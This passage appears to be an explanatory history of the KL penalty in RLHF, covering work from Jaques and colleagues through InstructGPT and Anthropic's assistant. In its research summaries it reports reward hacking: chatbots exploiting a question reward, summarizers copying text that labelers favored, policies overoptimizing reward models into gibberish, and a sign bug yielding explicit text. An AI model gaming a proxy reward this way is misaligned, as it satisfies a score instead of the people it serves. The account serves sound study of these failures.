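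The second is that the policy itself avoids such tokens. Jaques and colleagues used c = 2, so a token with a probability of one in a million under the language model needs an estimated advantage of about 28 reward units to match one with a probability near 1. In their words, the log-probability term steers the policy toward choices that are "realistic and likely to be in the offline data". This adds a reason for the penalty to those from 2017, which is to keep the policy near the data because the value estimates are unreliable elsewhere. Peters and colleagues had a similar reason for limiting each policy update, but their reference was the policy that had produced the data.

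The argument is somewhat weaker here because the reference is a language model trained on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, while the data came from dozens of other models. A sentence can be good English and still be unlike anything in the data. The penalty then keeps the chatbot fluent, but the value estimate for that sentence may be as bad as it would be without the penalty. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses the method with a different reference, a network trained to imitate the policy that generated the data. This fits the argument better, though Jaques and colleagues point out that a small batch of conversations teaches a network much less about language than a large corpus does.

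They also used dropout to make the estimates more conservative. Dropout switches off a random part of a network, so each pass gives a slightly different value. Taking the lowest of five such values penalizes tokens whose values vary more between passes. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2020), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog*, recommend this as a more efficient alternative to double Q-learning, a standard remedy for overestimation.

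### What the raters thought

Jaques and colleagues compared their models with Batch Q, which is ordinary Q-learning on the fixed collection, and with DBCQ, a version of batch-constrained Q-learning. DBCQ draws candidate tokens from the frozen language model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It uses the same language model as the KL methods, but only to propose tokens.

Batch Q learned to exploit the reward for questions. It asked only questions, made every response as long as possible, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The KL-control chatbots stayed intelligible. This difference is consistent with measurements during training, in which the policies without the penalty quickly moved away from the language model and kept going.

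Eighty Mechanical Turk workers then chatted with the models and rated each from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the totals below can range from 5 to 35. A second round used a stronger language model with extra training to follow the sentiment and meaning of a conversation. Each total has a margin of error of about 1 to 2 points.

| Model | Total, first round | Total, second round |
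|---|---|---|
| Language model without reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 18.59 |
| KL control with Q-learning | 12.18 | 13.98 |
| KL control with Ψ-learning | 11.30 | 14.67 |
| DBCQ | 10.17 | 10.58 |
| Batch Q with dropout estimates | 9.38 | 11.07 |
| Batch Q | 8.70 | 11.91 |

Among the chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, those with a KL penalty did better in both rounds, and in the first round their advantage over Batch Q and DBCQ was statistically significant. DBCQ scored only 1.49 for fluency, against 2.88 for KL control with Q-learning, even though it drew every token from the language model. Drawing plausible tokens does not help much if the choice among them is close to random, and Jaques and colleagues explain that nothing held DBCQ's value network near the language model during training, so its estimates for ordinary sentences became unrealistic.

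But raters preferred the original language model to every model trained from it. The largest gap was in diversity, where the original scored 4.05 in the first round and the KL-control models scored 2.65 and 2.30. The trained chatbots repeated themselves, even though preserving variety was one of the reasons for the penalty. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

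Reinforcement learning had some of the intended effect. In the first round, the KL-control chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the original model did, but users did not rate the conversations more highly. When Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on one reward at a time, the best of the first group was rewarded for avoiding repetition. It scored 15.48, slightly below the original model's 16.03. They concluded that their rewards did not cover everything that makes a good conversation.

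The method was also tested on two simulated control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, where the reward measures exactly what matters. The reference was a network trained to predict the actions in the data. On the pole problem, across 50 runs in each of several conditions, the KL method did better than Batch Q, DBCQ, plain imitation and even the policy that had produced the data. When the data came only from an expert, Batch Q failed to learn, because an expert rarely gets into the situations from which a learner has to recover. In these tests, Jaques and colleagues gave log p a weight of 0.5 and −log π a weight of 0.1, which equals a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 plus a separate reward of 0.4 log p for actions that are likely under the reference.

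## Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences, 2019

Jaques and colleagues calculated their chatbots' rewards from the text of conversations, and those rewards missed much of what users wanted. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people directly which of several texts they preferred. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained GPT-2 to score well on it under a KL penalty, which is nearly the form RLHF takes today.

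Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI drew on two lines of research. Their method for learning a reward from comparisons follows a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who applied it to video games and simulated robots. For the penalty, they say they follow the 2017 and 2019 papers by Jaques and colleagues. Their reference list includes no control theory and omits Kappen, Todorov, Rawlik and Fox, and they give no source for the formula for the optimal policy. The penalty therefore passed from control theory to RLHF through Jaques and colleagues, who had cited Kappen, Todorov and Rawlik.

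### From comparisons to a reward

In two of the four tasks, the model had to continue a passage of fiction by up to 24 tokens, in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it had to summarize news articles or Reddit posts in up to 75 tokens.

The reference model ρ was the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 before reinforcement learning. For the fiction tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had first trained it further on a collection of books. They also sharpened its distribution by dividing the network's raw scores by a "temperature" below 1 before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.7, a token to which GPT-2 assigns ten times the probability of another becomes 27 times as likely. The penalty measures departures from this sharpened model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which closely reproduced the learning curves for the fiction tasks, reports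 that in an informal test without the scaling, the divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

Training had three steps:

1. ρ writes four responses to each prompt, and a labeler from the company Scale AI picks the best.
2. A copy of ρ with a new final layer, which outputs a single score, learns to predict the labelers' picks. This is the reward model.
3. A second copy of ρ becomes the policy, and PPO trains it to maximize the score minus the penalty.

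With four options, labelers get more comparisons out of each prompt they read. In an earlier version, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training as they got used to the policy's changing output.

If x is the prompt and y_b the response that the labeler picked, the reward model r gives that pick a probability of

exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

where the sum runs over the four responses. Training maximizes the average log of this probability. If the picked response scores 1 and the others 0, the probability is 2.72/5.72, or 0.48. If all four score the same, it is 0.25. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the labels do not determine where zero lies. Ziegler and colleagues shift and rescale the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over ρ's own responses. This gives β a readable unit. At β = 0.1, one nat of divergence costs a tenth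 of a standard deviation in score.

The policy π is then trained on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is KL(π, ρ). The released code applies the penalty to each token and adds the score to the last token's reward. Hugging Face gives an example with three tokens whose log ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 after one update. With a score of 0.4 and β = 0.15, the three rewards are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. The first two tokens get small positive rewards because the policy has made them less likely, just as Todorov's controller is rewarded for transitions it has made rarer.

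Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. The network overfitted because they had at most 60,000 labels but trained the policy on two million responses.

### Three purposes for the penalty

The paper gives three reasons for the penalty, and control effort is not among them.

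One purpose of the KL penalty is to play "the role of an entropy bonus". Jaques and colleagues had relied on the same effect to keep their melodies varied.

The KL penalty is also meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model trained only on text from ρ may give meaningless scores to very different text. Jaques and colleagues had made a similar argument about value estimates for their chatbots, but their reference model had not produced the conversations in their data. In the GPT-2 work, ρ did generate the labeled text, at least at the start of training, so staying near ρ means staying near the labeled examples.

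The last reason applies only to the fiction tasks, where the penalty is part of the definition of the task. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, or the most vividly descriptive one, and their instructions did not mention grammar or relevance. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reward model could have learned little about coherence from the labels, since all four options came from ρ and were mostly coherent. In these tasks the penalty would be needed even with a perfect model of the labelers' judgments of style. For summaries, the instructions did include whether the text was useful, accurate and understandable on its own.

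### A controller for β

Two training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the results hard to compare. For the fiction tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust. After each batch of responses they computed

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β (1 + 0.1e)

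Suppose the target is 10 nats and β is 0.15. If the measured divergence is 11 nats, e is 0.1 and β rises to 0.1515. If it is 15 nats, e would be 0.5, but it is capped at 0.2, so β rises to 0.153. A divergence of 8 nats or less lowers β to 0.147. β can rise by at most 2% per batch, so it needs at least 35 batches to double, and a full run on the fiction tasks had nearly 2,000 batches.

PPO's own adaptive coefficient limited the size of each update, while this rule sets how far the policy ends up from a fixed reference. In effect, the target divergence is chosen in advance, and the rule adjusts β until the policy reaches it.

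The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment. A policy that sampled from ρ but kept only one kind of continuation would have a KL divergence from ρ of 6 nats if about one in 400 of ρ's continuations were of that kind, and 10 nats if about one in 22,000 were. Over 24 tokens, the targets average 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

Because the target covers the whole response, it does not carry over to longer texts. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the writer Gwern applied the released code to folk tunes of up to 256 tokens and found that the original settings, a starting coefficient of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats, penalized divergence so heavily that they "effectively" prevented exploration. Gwern changed them to 0.02 and 25 nats. Per token, even the looser target is less than half the original one for fiction. The reward model still gave high scores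 to tunes that repeated the same few notes, and Gwern had to blacklist such patterns by hand. In a blind comparison, the trained model's tunes won only 93 of 210 times.

The controller also reacts slowly. When Hugging Face trained a larger GPT-2 with a version of the Adam optimizer that takes bigger early steps, the divergence in one run reached 17.5 nats, against a target of 6.

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. With these values, a gain of one standard deviation in score offsets the penalty on 10 nats of divergence for news and 33 for Reddit. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a later return to small fixed coefficients.

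### Training with and without the penalty

To test the method with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews. The policy, a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, continued passages of fiction, and its reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive. Training the policy with a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices worked nearly as well as training it on the classifier's reward directly.

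When the reward is known, one can also estimate the best attainable result. The optimal policy is ρ reweighted by exp(r/β), so one can sample many continuations from ρ and average their rewards using those weights. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with this estimate at a range of divergences. After two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training was approaching, and the main models probably stopped some way short of it.

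At larger divergences, rewards kept rising and the text became less natural, but the researchers could no longer estimate the optimum because it required too many samples. The number needed grows roughly as the exponential of the divergence, from about 3,000 per prompt at 8 nats to nearly 500 million at 20. Kappen had the same problem with unsteered particles, since almost none of them got through the openings in the wall.

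In the appendix, a model trained without the penalty gave the same reply to three different passages: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A second model, trained with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, gave replies that varied somewhat but were also gibberish, full of the phrase "Love this ride". Both models reached an average score of about 8, which means that the classifier assigned a 99.97% probability to the text being positive.

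A KL penalty is the sum of an entropy bonus and a reward for text that is likely under ρ. The second model, which kept only the entropy bonus, did not produce readable text, so the other term must be responsible for coherence. This fits the results for melodies, where leaving out the entropy term during learning made no clear difference to listeners.

These samples are better evidence that the penalty helps define the task than that it protects a reward model. The classifier in this experiment was the true reward by construction, so the policies were optimizing the intended reward, which did not depend on whether sentences were coherent. The samples are also few and have no human ratings.

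### Fiction in the requested style

Five thousand comparisons from real labelers were enough for the fiction tasks. Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 new passages and had three labelers judge each comparison. The majority preferred the trained model to ρ 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The majority also preferred the sentiment model to one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

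The samples show that fine-tuning changed the mood of the text but left the grammar and the scene intact. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. Before fine-tuning, the model continues with ordinary introductions and questions. After fine-tuning, it has the constable stand up and smile, or wave the visitors in with twinkling eyes.

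Labeling the policy's new output during training did not help either, as expected if the reward model was still reliable for a policy 6 to 10 nats from ρ. This is weak evidence that the KL penalty kept the reward model reliable, because judging whether a sentence is cheerful may be easy enough that the model would have been reliable further from ρ too.

The labelers who judged the final models came from the same pool as those who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous" because it shows only that the model satisfied the labelers, not that the labelers judged what the researchers cared about. When picking the best of four continuations for sentiment, two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

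### Summaries that copied

Labelers preferred summaries from the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to those written by humans 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts, but the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

| Model | Sentences copied, news | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
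| GPT-2 after preference training | 97.5% | 71.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after supervised training | 16.4% | 3.1% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after both | 30.4% | 6.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The copying was somewhat selective. The model reproduced the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 also skipped such openings before preference training, so the training may have contributed nothing to this selectivity.

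Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, as the last two columns suggest, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before training and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the habit. But this doesn't explain why labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to human summaries, 89% of the time for news and 97% for Reddit. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that the researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Its explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

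The reward model had correctly learned what labelers picked, rather than failing outside its valid range. The KL penalty could not correct this, because a sentence copied from a news article is fluent, on topic and well within what GPT-2 might write. If 8.3% of GPT-2's sentences for news were already copies, copying every sentence adds roughly 2.5 nats of KL divergence per sentence. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is a quarter of a standard deviation in score. For Reddit posts, it is about a tenth of a standard deviation. A moderate preference for copying among labelers would outweigh either penalty.

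The choice of reference affected copying, but not in the way this calculation predicts. When preference training started from a model that had already learned from human summaries, the resulting model copied far less. Yet for news, that starting model copied twice as many sentences as plain GPT-2, so copying should have incurred a smaller KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may be related to how PPO finds improvements, since training stopped well short of the optimum in the one experiment where they could check. The summaries with less copying were also much less accurate, and labelers preferred the copying model to this one 74% of the time for news and 80% for Reddit.

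Summarization was also the task where new labels during training seemed to matter. Labelers preferred the model trained with them to one trained only on labels of ρ's output, by 65% to 35% for news and 64% to 36% for Reddit. This suggests that the penalty alone did not keep the policy to outputs that the first reward model could score reliably. However, each model came from a single expensive run, and the comparisons were noisy enough that the model with 60,000 Reddit labels lost to the one with 30,000. Continuous labeling also made it harder to catch careless labelers, which is partly why nobody noticed the preference for copying in time. Hugging Face could not reproduce the copying behavior when it attempted the Reddit task. Its training was slow and brittle, and the model overfitted in other ways.

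### The reversed sign

During the work on sentiment, someone at OpenAI reorganized the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R would give

−r + β log(π/ρ)

which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference, and should produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. OpenAI never published the details. Jai and Writer (2024), in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, suggest that the code used the faulty sign in two places, so that the penalty flipped twice and the score only once. The policy was then maximizing

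−r − β log(π/ρ)

This is an ordinary KL-penalized objective with the opposite goal. Its optimum is ρ reweighted by exp(−r/β), so the lowest-scoring continuations gain the most.

The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model had learned this, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent, which the paper called "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

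The penalty worked as intended throughout. It kept the model close to ρ and its text fluent, so the output was offensive instead of meaningless. The penalty uses ρ only to measure how likely a text is, not whether it is explicit, and a model trained on web pages and novels can write explicit scenes. The reward, with its sign reversed, determined what the model wrote about.

The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem after it had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let a labeler halt the training. In the forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, some participants took the incident as a warning about sign errors in far more capable systems. Others replied that developers would notice and switch the system off, as OpenAI did.

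## Summarization in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022

After labelers had rewarded copying in 2019, OpenAI changed how it collected comparisons and which reference model it used. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The models had the same design as GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Between training runs, labelers now worked through large batches of comparisons. The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

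This time reinforcement learning did not make the larger model copy more. About 46% of the two-word sequences in its summaries also appeared in the post, compared with 49% before reinforcement learning. The labeling, the reference and the model size all changed at once, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

### A reference that already does the task

In 2019 the reference for summaries was usually the pretrained GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues first trained their models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. This supervised model was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and served as the reference ρ. As in 2019, the policy was trained on the reward model's score minus β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for the summary to the reference's.

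The main runs used a fixed β of 0.05. Labelers compared two summaries at a time, and the reward model learned scores whose difference is the log odds that a labeler prefers one summary to the other. If one summary scores 1 point higher, the model therefore predicts that labelers will prefer it 73% of the time. At β = 0.05, that extra point offsets the penalty on 20 nats of KL divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The researchers no longer needed the penalty to keep fiction coherent, because they trained only on summaries, and labelers judged how clear those were.

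The argument about the reward model assumes that its training data is close to the reference. By the end of the project this was only partly true, because labelers had also compared summaries from earlier reinforcement-learning policies. The data for the final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies 9.4 or 19.0 nats away from the 1.3B reference. The final 1.3B policy ended 18.0 nats away, and the reward model had already been trained on many summaries from about that distance. How far a policy can safely move therefore depends on which policies wrote the labeled summaries, as well as on the reference.

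### Preference rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model with a range of penalty coefficients to find out how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. As β fell and the policies moved away from the reference policy, the summaries improved at first. As the policies moved further away, the summaries got worse, although the reward model predicted that labelers would increasingly like them. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

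Policies trained against this reward model ended 3.8 nats from the reference at β = 0.10, 9.4 at β = 0.07 and 19.0 at β = 0.05. The furthest policy in the experiment reached 250 nats. In a summary of at most 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, so this policy typically gave its chosen tokens about 180 times the probability the reference did. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", and its summaries of different posts repeat much of the same wording, often ending in "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

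A KL penalty can prevent this kind of failure, unlike the copying in 2019, because the supervised model would almost never write such text. The experiment shows that a weak enough penalty lets the policy ruin its summaries. It does not compare the penalty with stopping training early, but later controlled measurements did.

Divergence is also not a reliable measure of how far a policy has overoptimized. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. Even with N = 512, this policy is only 5.2 nats from the reference. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy was farther from the reference.

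When labelers chose between two summaries from the 6.7B policy, 47% of their choices went to the one to which the supervised reference model assigned the higher probability, which is no better than chance. The reward model predicted 62% of these choices. Among ordinary summaries from the trained policy, a high probability under the reference was not a sign of quality, so the penalty could keep the policy away from gibberish but could not help it choose the better of two readable summaries.

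Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from a single task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked of GPT-3. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, with the help of about 40 contractors:

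1. Labelers write good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a 6B reward model learns from every pair. Nine responses give 36 pairs.
3. PPO trains the supervised model on 31,000 customer prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores.

In the last stage, the InstructGPT models maximize

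E[ r(x, y) − β log ( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(x) ]

The first average runs over customer prompts and the policy's responses, and the second over text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They apply the KL penalty at each token, and the only reason they give for it is "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". A score advantage of 1 now offsets 50 nats, though responses could be up to 1,000 tokens long, much longer than Reddit summaries.

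Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also varied β while keeping the pretraining term, and asked labelers to rate the results. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. This is more direct evidence for the penalty than the samples of gibberish from 2019, because people rated the output and the reward came from human preferences. It does not show why the penalty helped. Exploiting the reward model would lower the ratings, but unstable training might too.

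### Lost abilities and the pretraining term

Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid it because it gives people a reason to use the more capable but less aligned model. These are the scores of the 175B models when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO with the KL penalty | PPO with the KL penalty and pretraining term |
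|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO started from a slightly different supervised model than the one in the table. This starting model, which was also the reference model, was trained with fewer passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.

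Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, raising β without the pretraining term. They used the original GPT-3 as the reference, so that the penalty would keep the policy close to a model that still had the lost abilities. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the policy received much less reward. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results. The pretraining term repaired the losses on both tests once γ reached about 20, with only a small drop in reward. Labelers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value of γ.

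The likely reason is that the two terms cover different texts. Maximizing the average of log π over pretraining text minimizes the KL divergence of the pretraining distribution from the policy, because the two quantities sum to a constant. The policy is the second argument of this divergence, whereas it is the first in the ordinary penalty. The ordinary penalty averages over the policy's responses to customer prompts, few of which resemble DROP questions, so training can change how the network handles other inputs without increasing that average. The pretraining term averages over a broad sample of text, so it penalizes forgetting across all the kinds of text in that sample. Ouyang and colleagues likewise conclude that the pretraining data are critical for keeping the model's abilities.

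The term doubled the training time, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that it can reinforce undesirable behavior found in the pretraining data. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3B model gave answers that were both true and informative 52% of the time without the term and 29% with it. The term also did not fully restore the performance lost in fine-tuning. On DROP without solved examples, the 175B GPT-3 scored 27.5, while InstructGPT scored 15.2 even with the term. The supervised model had scored only 15.8, so staying close to it could not have prevented most of that loss.

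### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared ways to preserve abilities in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they repeatedly sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward, rather than using PPO. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined.

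The best remedy was to average the weights of the models from before and after this training:

θ(average) = (1 − α) θ(before) + α θ(after)

where α is between 0 and 1. At nearly every level of reward, the averaged models kept more of their old abilities than models trained with the alternatives. These included stopping early, penalizing changes in the weights, and penalizing the squared difference between the new and old output probabilities. Averaging also lowers the reward, but by less for the same amount of ability preserved. Lin and colleagues report a similar conclusion from a comparison with the KL penalty under PPO.

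Averaging also beat training on pretraining text, the approach behind InstructGPT's extra term, on two of three benchmarks. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the pretraining data, of which their sample covered only about 0.01%. Most of this evidence comes from one small model, although they also applied a refined version of averaging, with a different α for different layers, to a 7-billion-parameter model. Both studies found a method that preserved abilities better than a stronger KL penalty did.

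### Anthropic's much smaller coefficient

Anthropic used the same objective with a very small KL penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. They made their reference model by context distillation rather than from demonstrations, training it to respond as if it had been given a long prompt describing a good assistant. They took the KL penalty from Stiennon and colleagues without stating its purpose, set its coefficient to 0.001, and wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

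The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. The scores are also log odds, and a score advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5%. A score advantage of 1 offsets a divergence of 1,000 nats, compared with 50 nats for InstructGPT and 20 for the summarizer.

Bai and colleagues worried that policies would exploit the reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit its particular errors. Larger reward models were more robust to this exploitation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that both models share. To counter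 exploitation, they collected comparisons of responses from the latest policies roughly every week and retrained the reward models.

Anthropic's larger models did not need a strong penalty to keep their abilities. After RLHF, the 13B and 52B models scored higher than before on standard tests when the prompt had no solved examples, and about the same when it did, while small models got worse. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less. The losses of the much larger InstructGPT do not fit easily with this, but they were greatest on SQuAD, DROP and translation, which Anthropic did not test. Both groups used HellaSwag, on which OpenAI's supervised model already scored below GPT-3. Anthropic had no such supervised stage, which may explain part of the difference.

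### Reward and the square root of the divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under this relationship, if reward has risen by 1 at 4 nats, it will have risen by 2 at 16 nats and by 3 at 36.

The paper explains why reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence by considering a small change of size δ in the policy. The initial policy did not maximize the reward, so the reward changes in proportion to δ, while the KL divergence grows with δ², as it does for any small change. On this account, most of RLHF consists of small changes to the policy.

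The exponential reweighting gives the same law under a different assumption. If the scores of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy at coefficient β has an average score σ²/β higher than the reference's, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), even when the change is large. This curve is also an upper limit, because no policy has a higher average score at the same divergence. Bai and colleagues guessed that their line might be an upper limit. The formula also implies that halving β quadruples the divergence. In the summarization runs, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five.

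Bai and colleagues speculate that along the straight part of the curve, training only makes existing behaviors more frequent, and that a departure from the line could reveal new behaviors. But the reward on this curve is the reward model's score, so people's opinion of a policy can fall while the policy stays on the line.

### The stated reasons, 2019 to 2022

| Purpose of the KL penalty | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Bai and colleagues, 2022 |
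|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Stated | Stated, with exploration as an aim | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coherent, relevant text | Stated for fiction | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Keeping the reward model reliable | Stated | Stated | The only reason | Not stated |
| Preserving abilities | Not stated | Not stated | Tested and found insufficient | Not stated |

In 2019, preventing proxy failure, in which a policy scores well on the reward model without pleasing people, was one of several stated purposes of the KL penalty. The 2020 summarization paper dropped coherence as a purpose, along with the fiction tasks. It still listed preventing proxy failure second, but Stiennon and colleagues ran an experiment that showed how bad the failure could get. In 2022, the InstructGPT paper gave preventing proxy failure as the only reason for the penalty and didn't mention the entropy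 bonus in its explanation, although the formula still contains it.

In 2017, Jaques and colleagues used the penalty to preserve what a network had learned. They checked the result on melodies, the only kind of output the network produced. In the 2022 tests, by contrast, InstructGPT's performance losses appeared on tasks unlike most of the prompts on which OpenAI computed the penalty.

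## The optimal policy as a reweighted reference model

Without its pretraining term, the InstructGPT objective is a control problem of the kind Todorov solved in 2006. The correspondence is exact for ordinary text generation. Later researchers used his solution to design training methods and to argue about what RLHF does to a model.

### Tokens as transitions

Todorov's controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly, which is unrealistic when something like wind also affects the next state. In text generation, each token leads to exactly one next state and different tokens lead to different states, so a model that sets the token probabilities also sets the next-state probabilities.

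| Todorov's theory | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the response so far |
| Passive dynamics | The reference model's next-token probabilities |
| Controlled transitions | The policy's next-token probabilities |
| State cost | Zero until the response ends |
| Final cost | Minus the reward for the response |
| Cost-to-go | Minus the highest attainable reward, net of KL penalties, from this point on |
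| Desirability | The average of exp(reward/β) over the ways in which the reference might finish the response |
| Temperature | The penalty coefficient β |

Because there are no state costs along the way, the linear Bellman equation reduces to

z(s) = Σ ρ(a|s) z(sa)

where sa is the text s with token a added. For a finished response y, z equals exp(r(y)/β). The desirability of an unfinished text is thus the average desirability of its continuations under the reference. The optimal policy picks token a with probability ρ(a|s) z(sa)/z(s), so it favors tokens that lead to more promising texts than the average.

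### Too many texts to list

The equation is linear, but it has one unknown for every possible text. Todorov's model of an arm had about 20 million states. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

Text also lacks the shared states that made Todorov's problems manageable. On a grid, many routes pass through the same cell, so solving for that cell once serves them all. A text can arise in only one way, by adding its tokens in order, so the possible responses form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Solving the equation backward through this tree saves no work, because it means summing over every complete response, just as computing the normalizer Z directly does.

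Since z(s) is an average under the reference, one can also estimate it by having the reference model finish the text many times, much as Kappen simulated unsteered particles. This works if good responses are fairly common. But if the average depends mainly on one response in a million, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it. Steering a response this way would also require a new estimate for each candidate token at every step. Developers therefore usually train a network to approximate the optimal policy.

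### An example with two tokens

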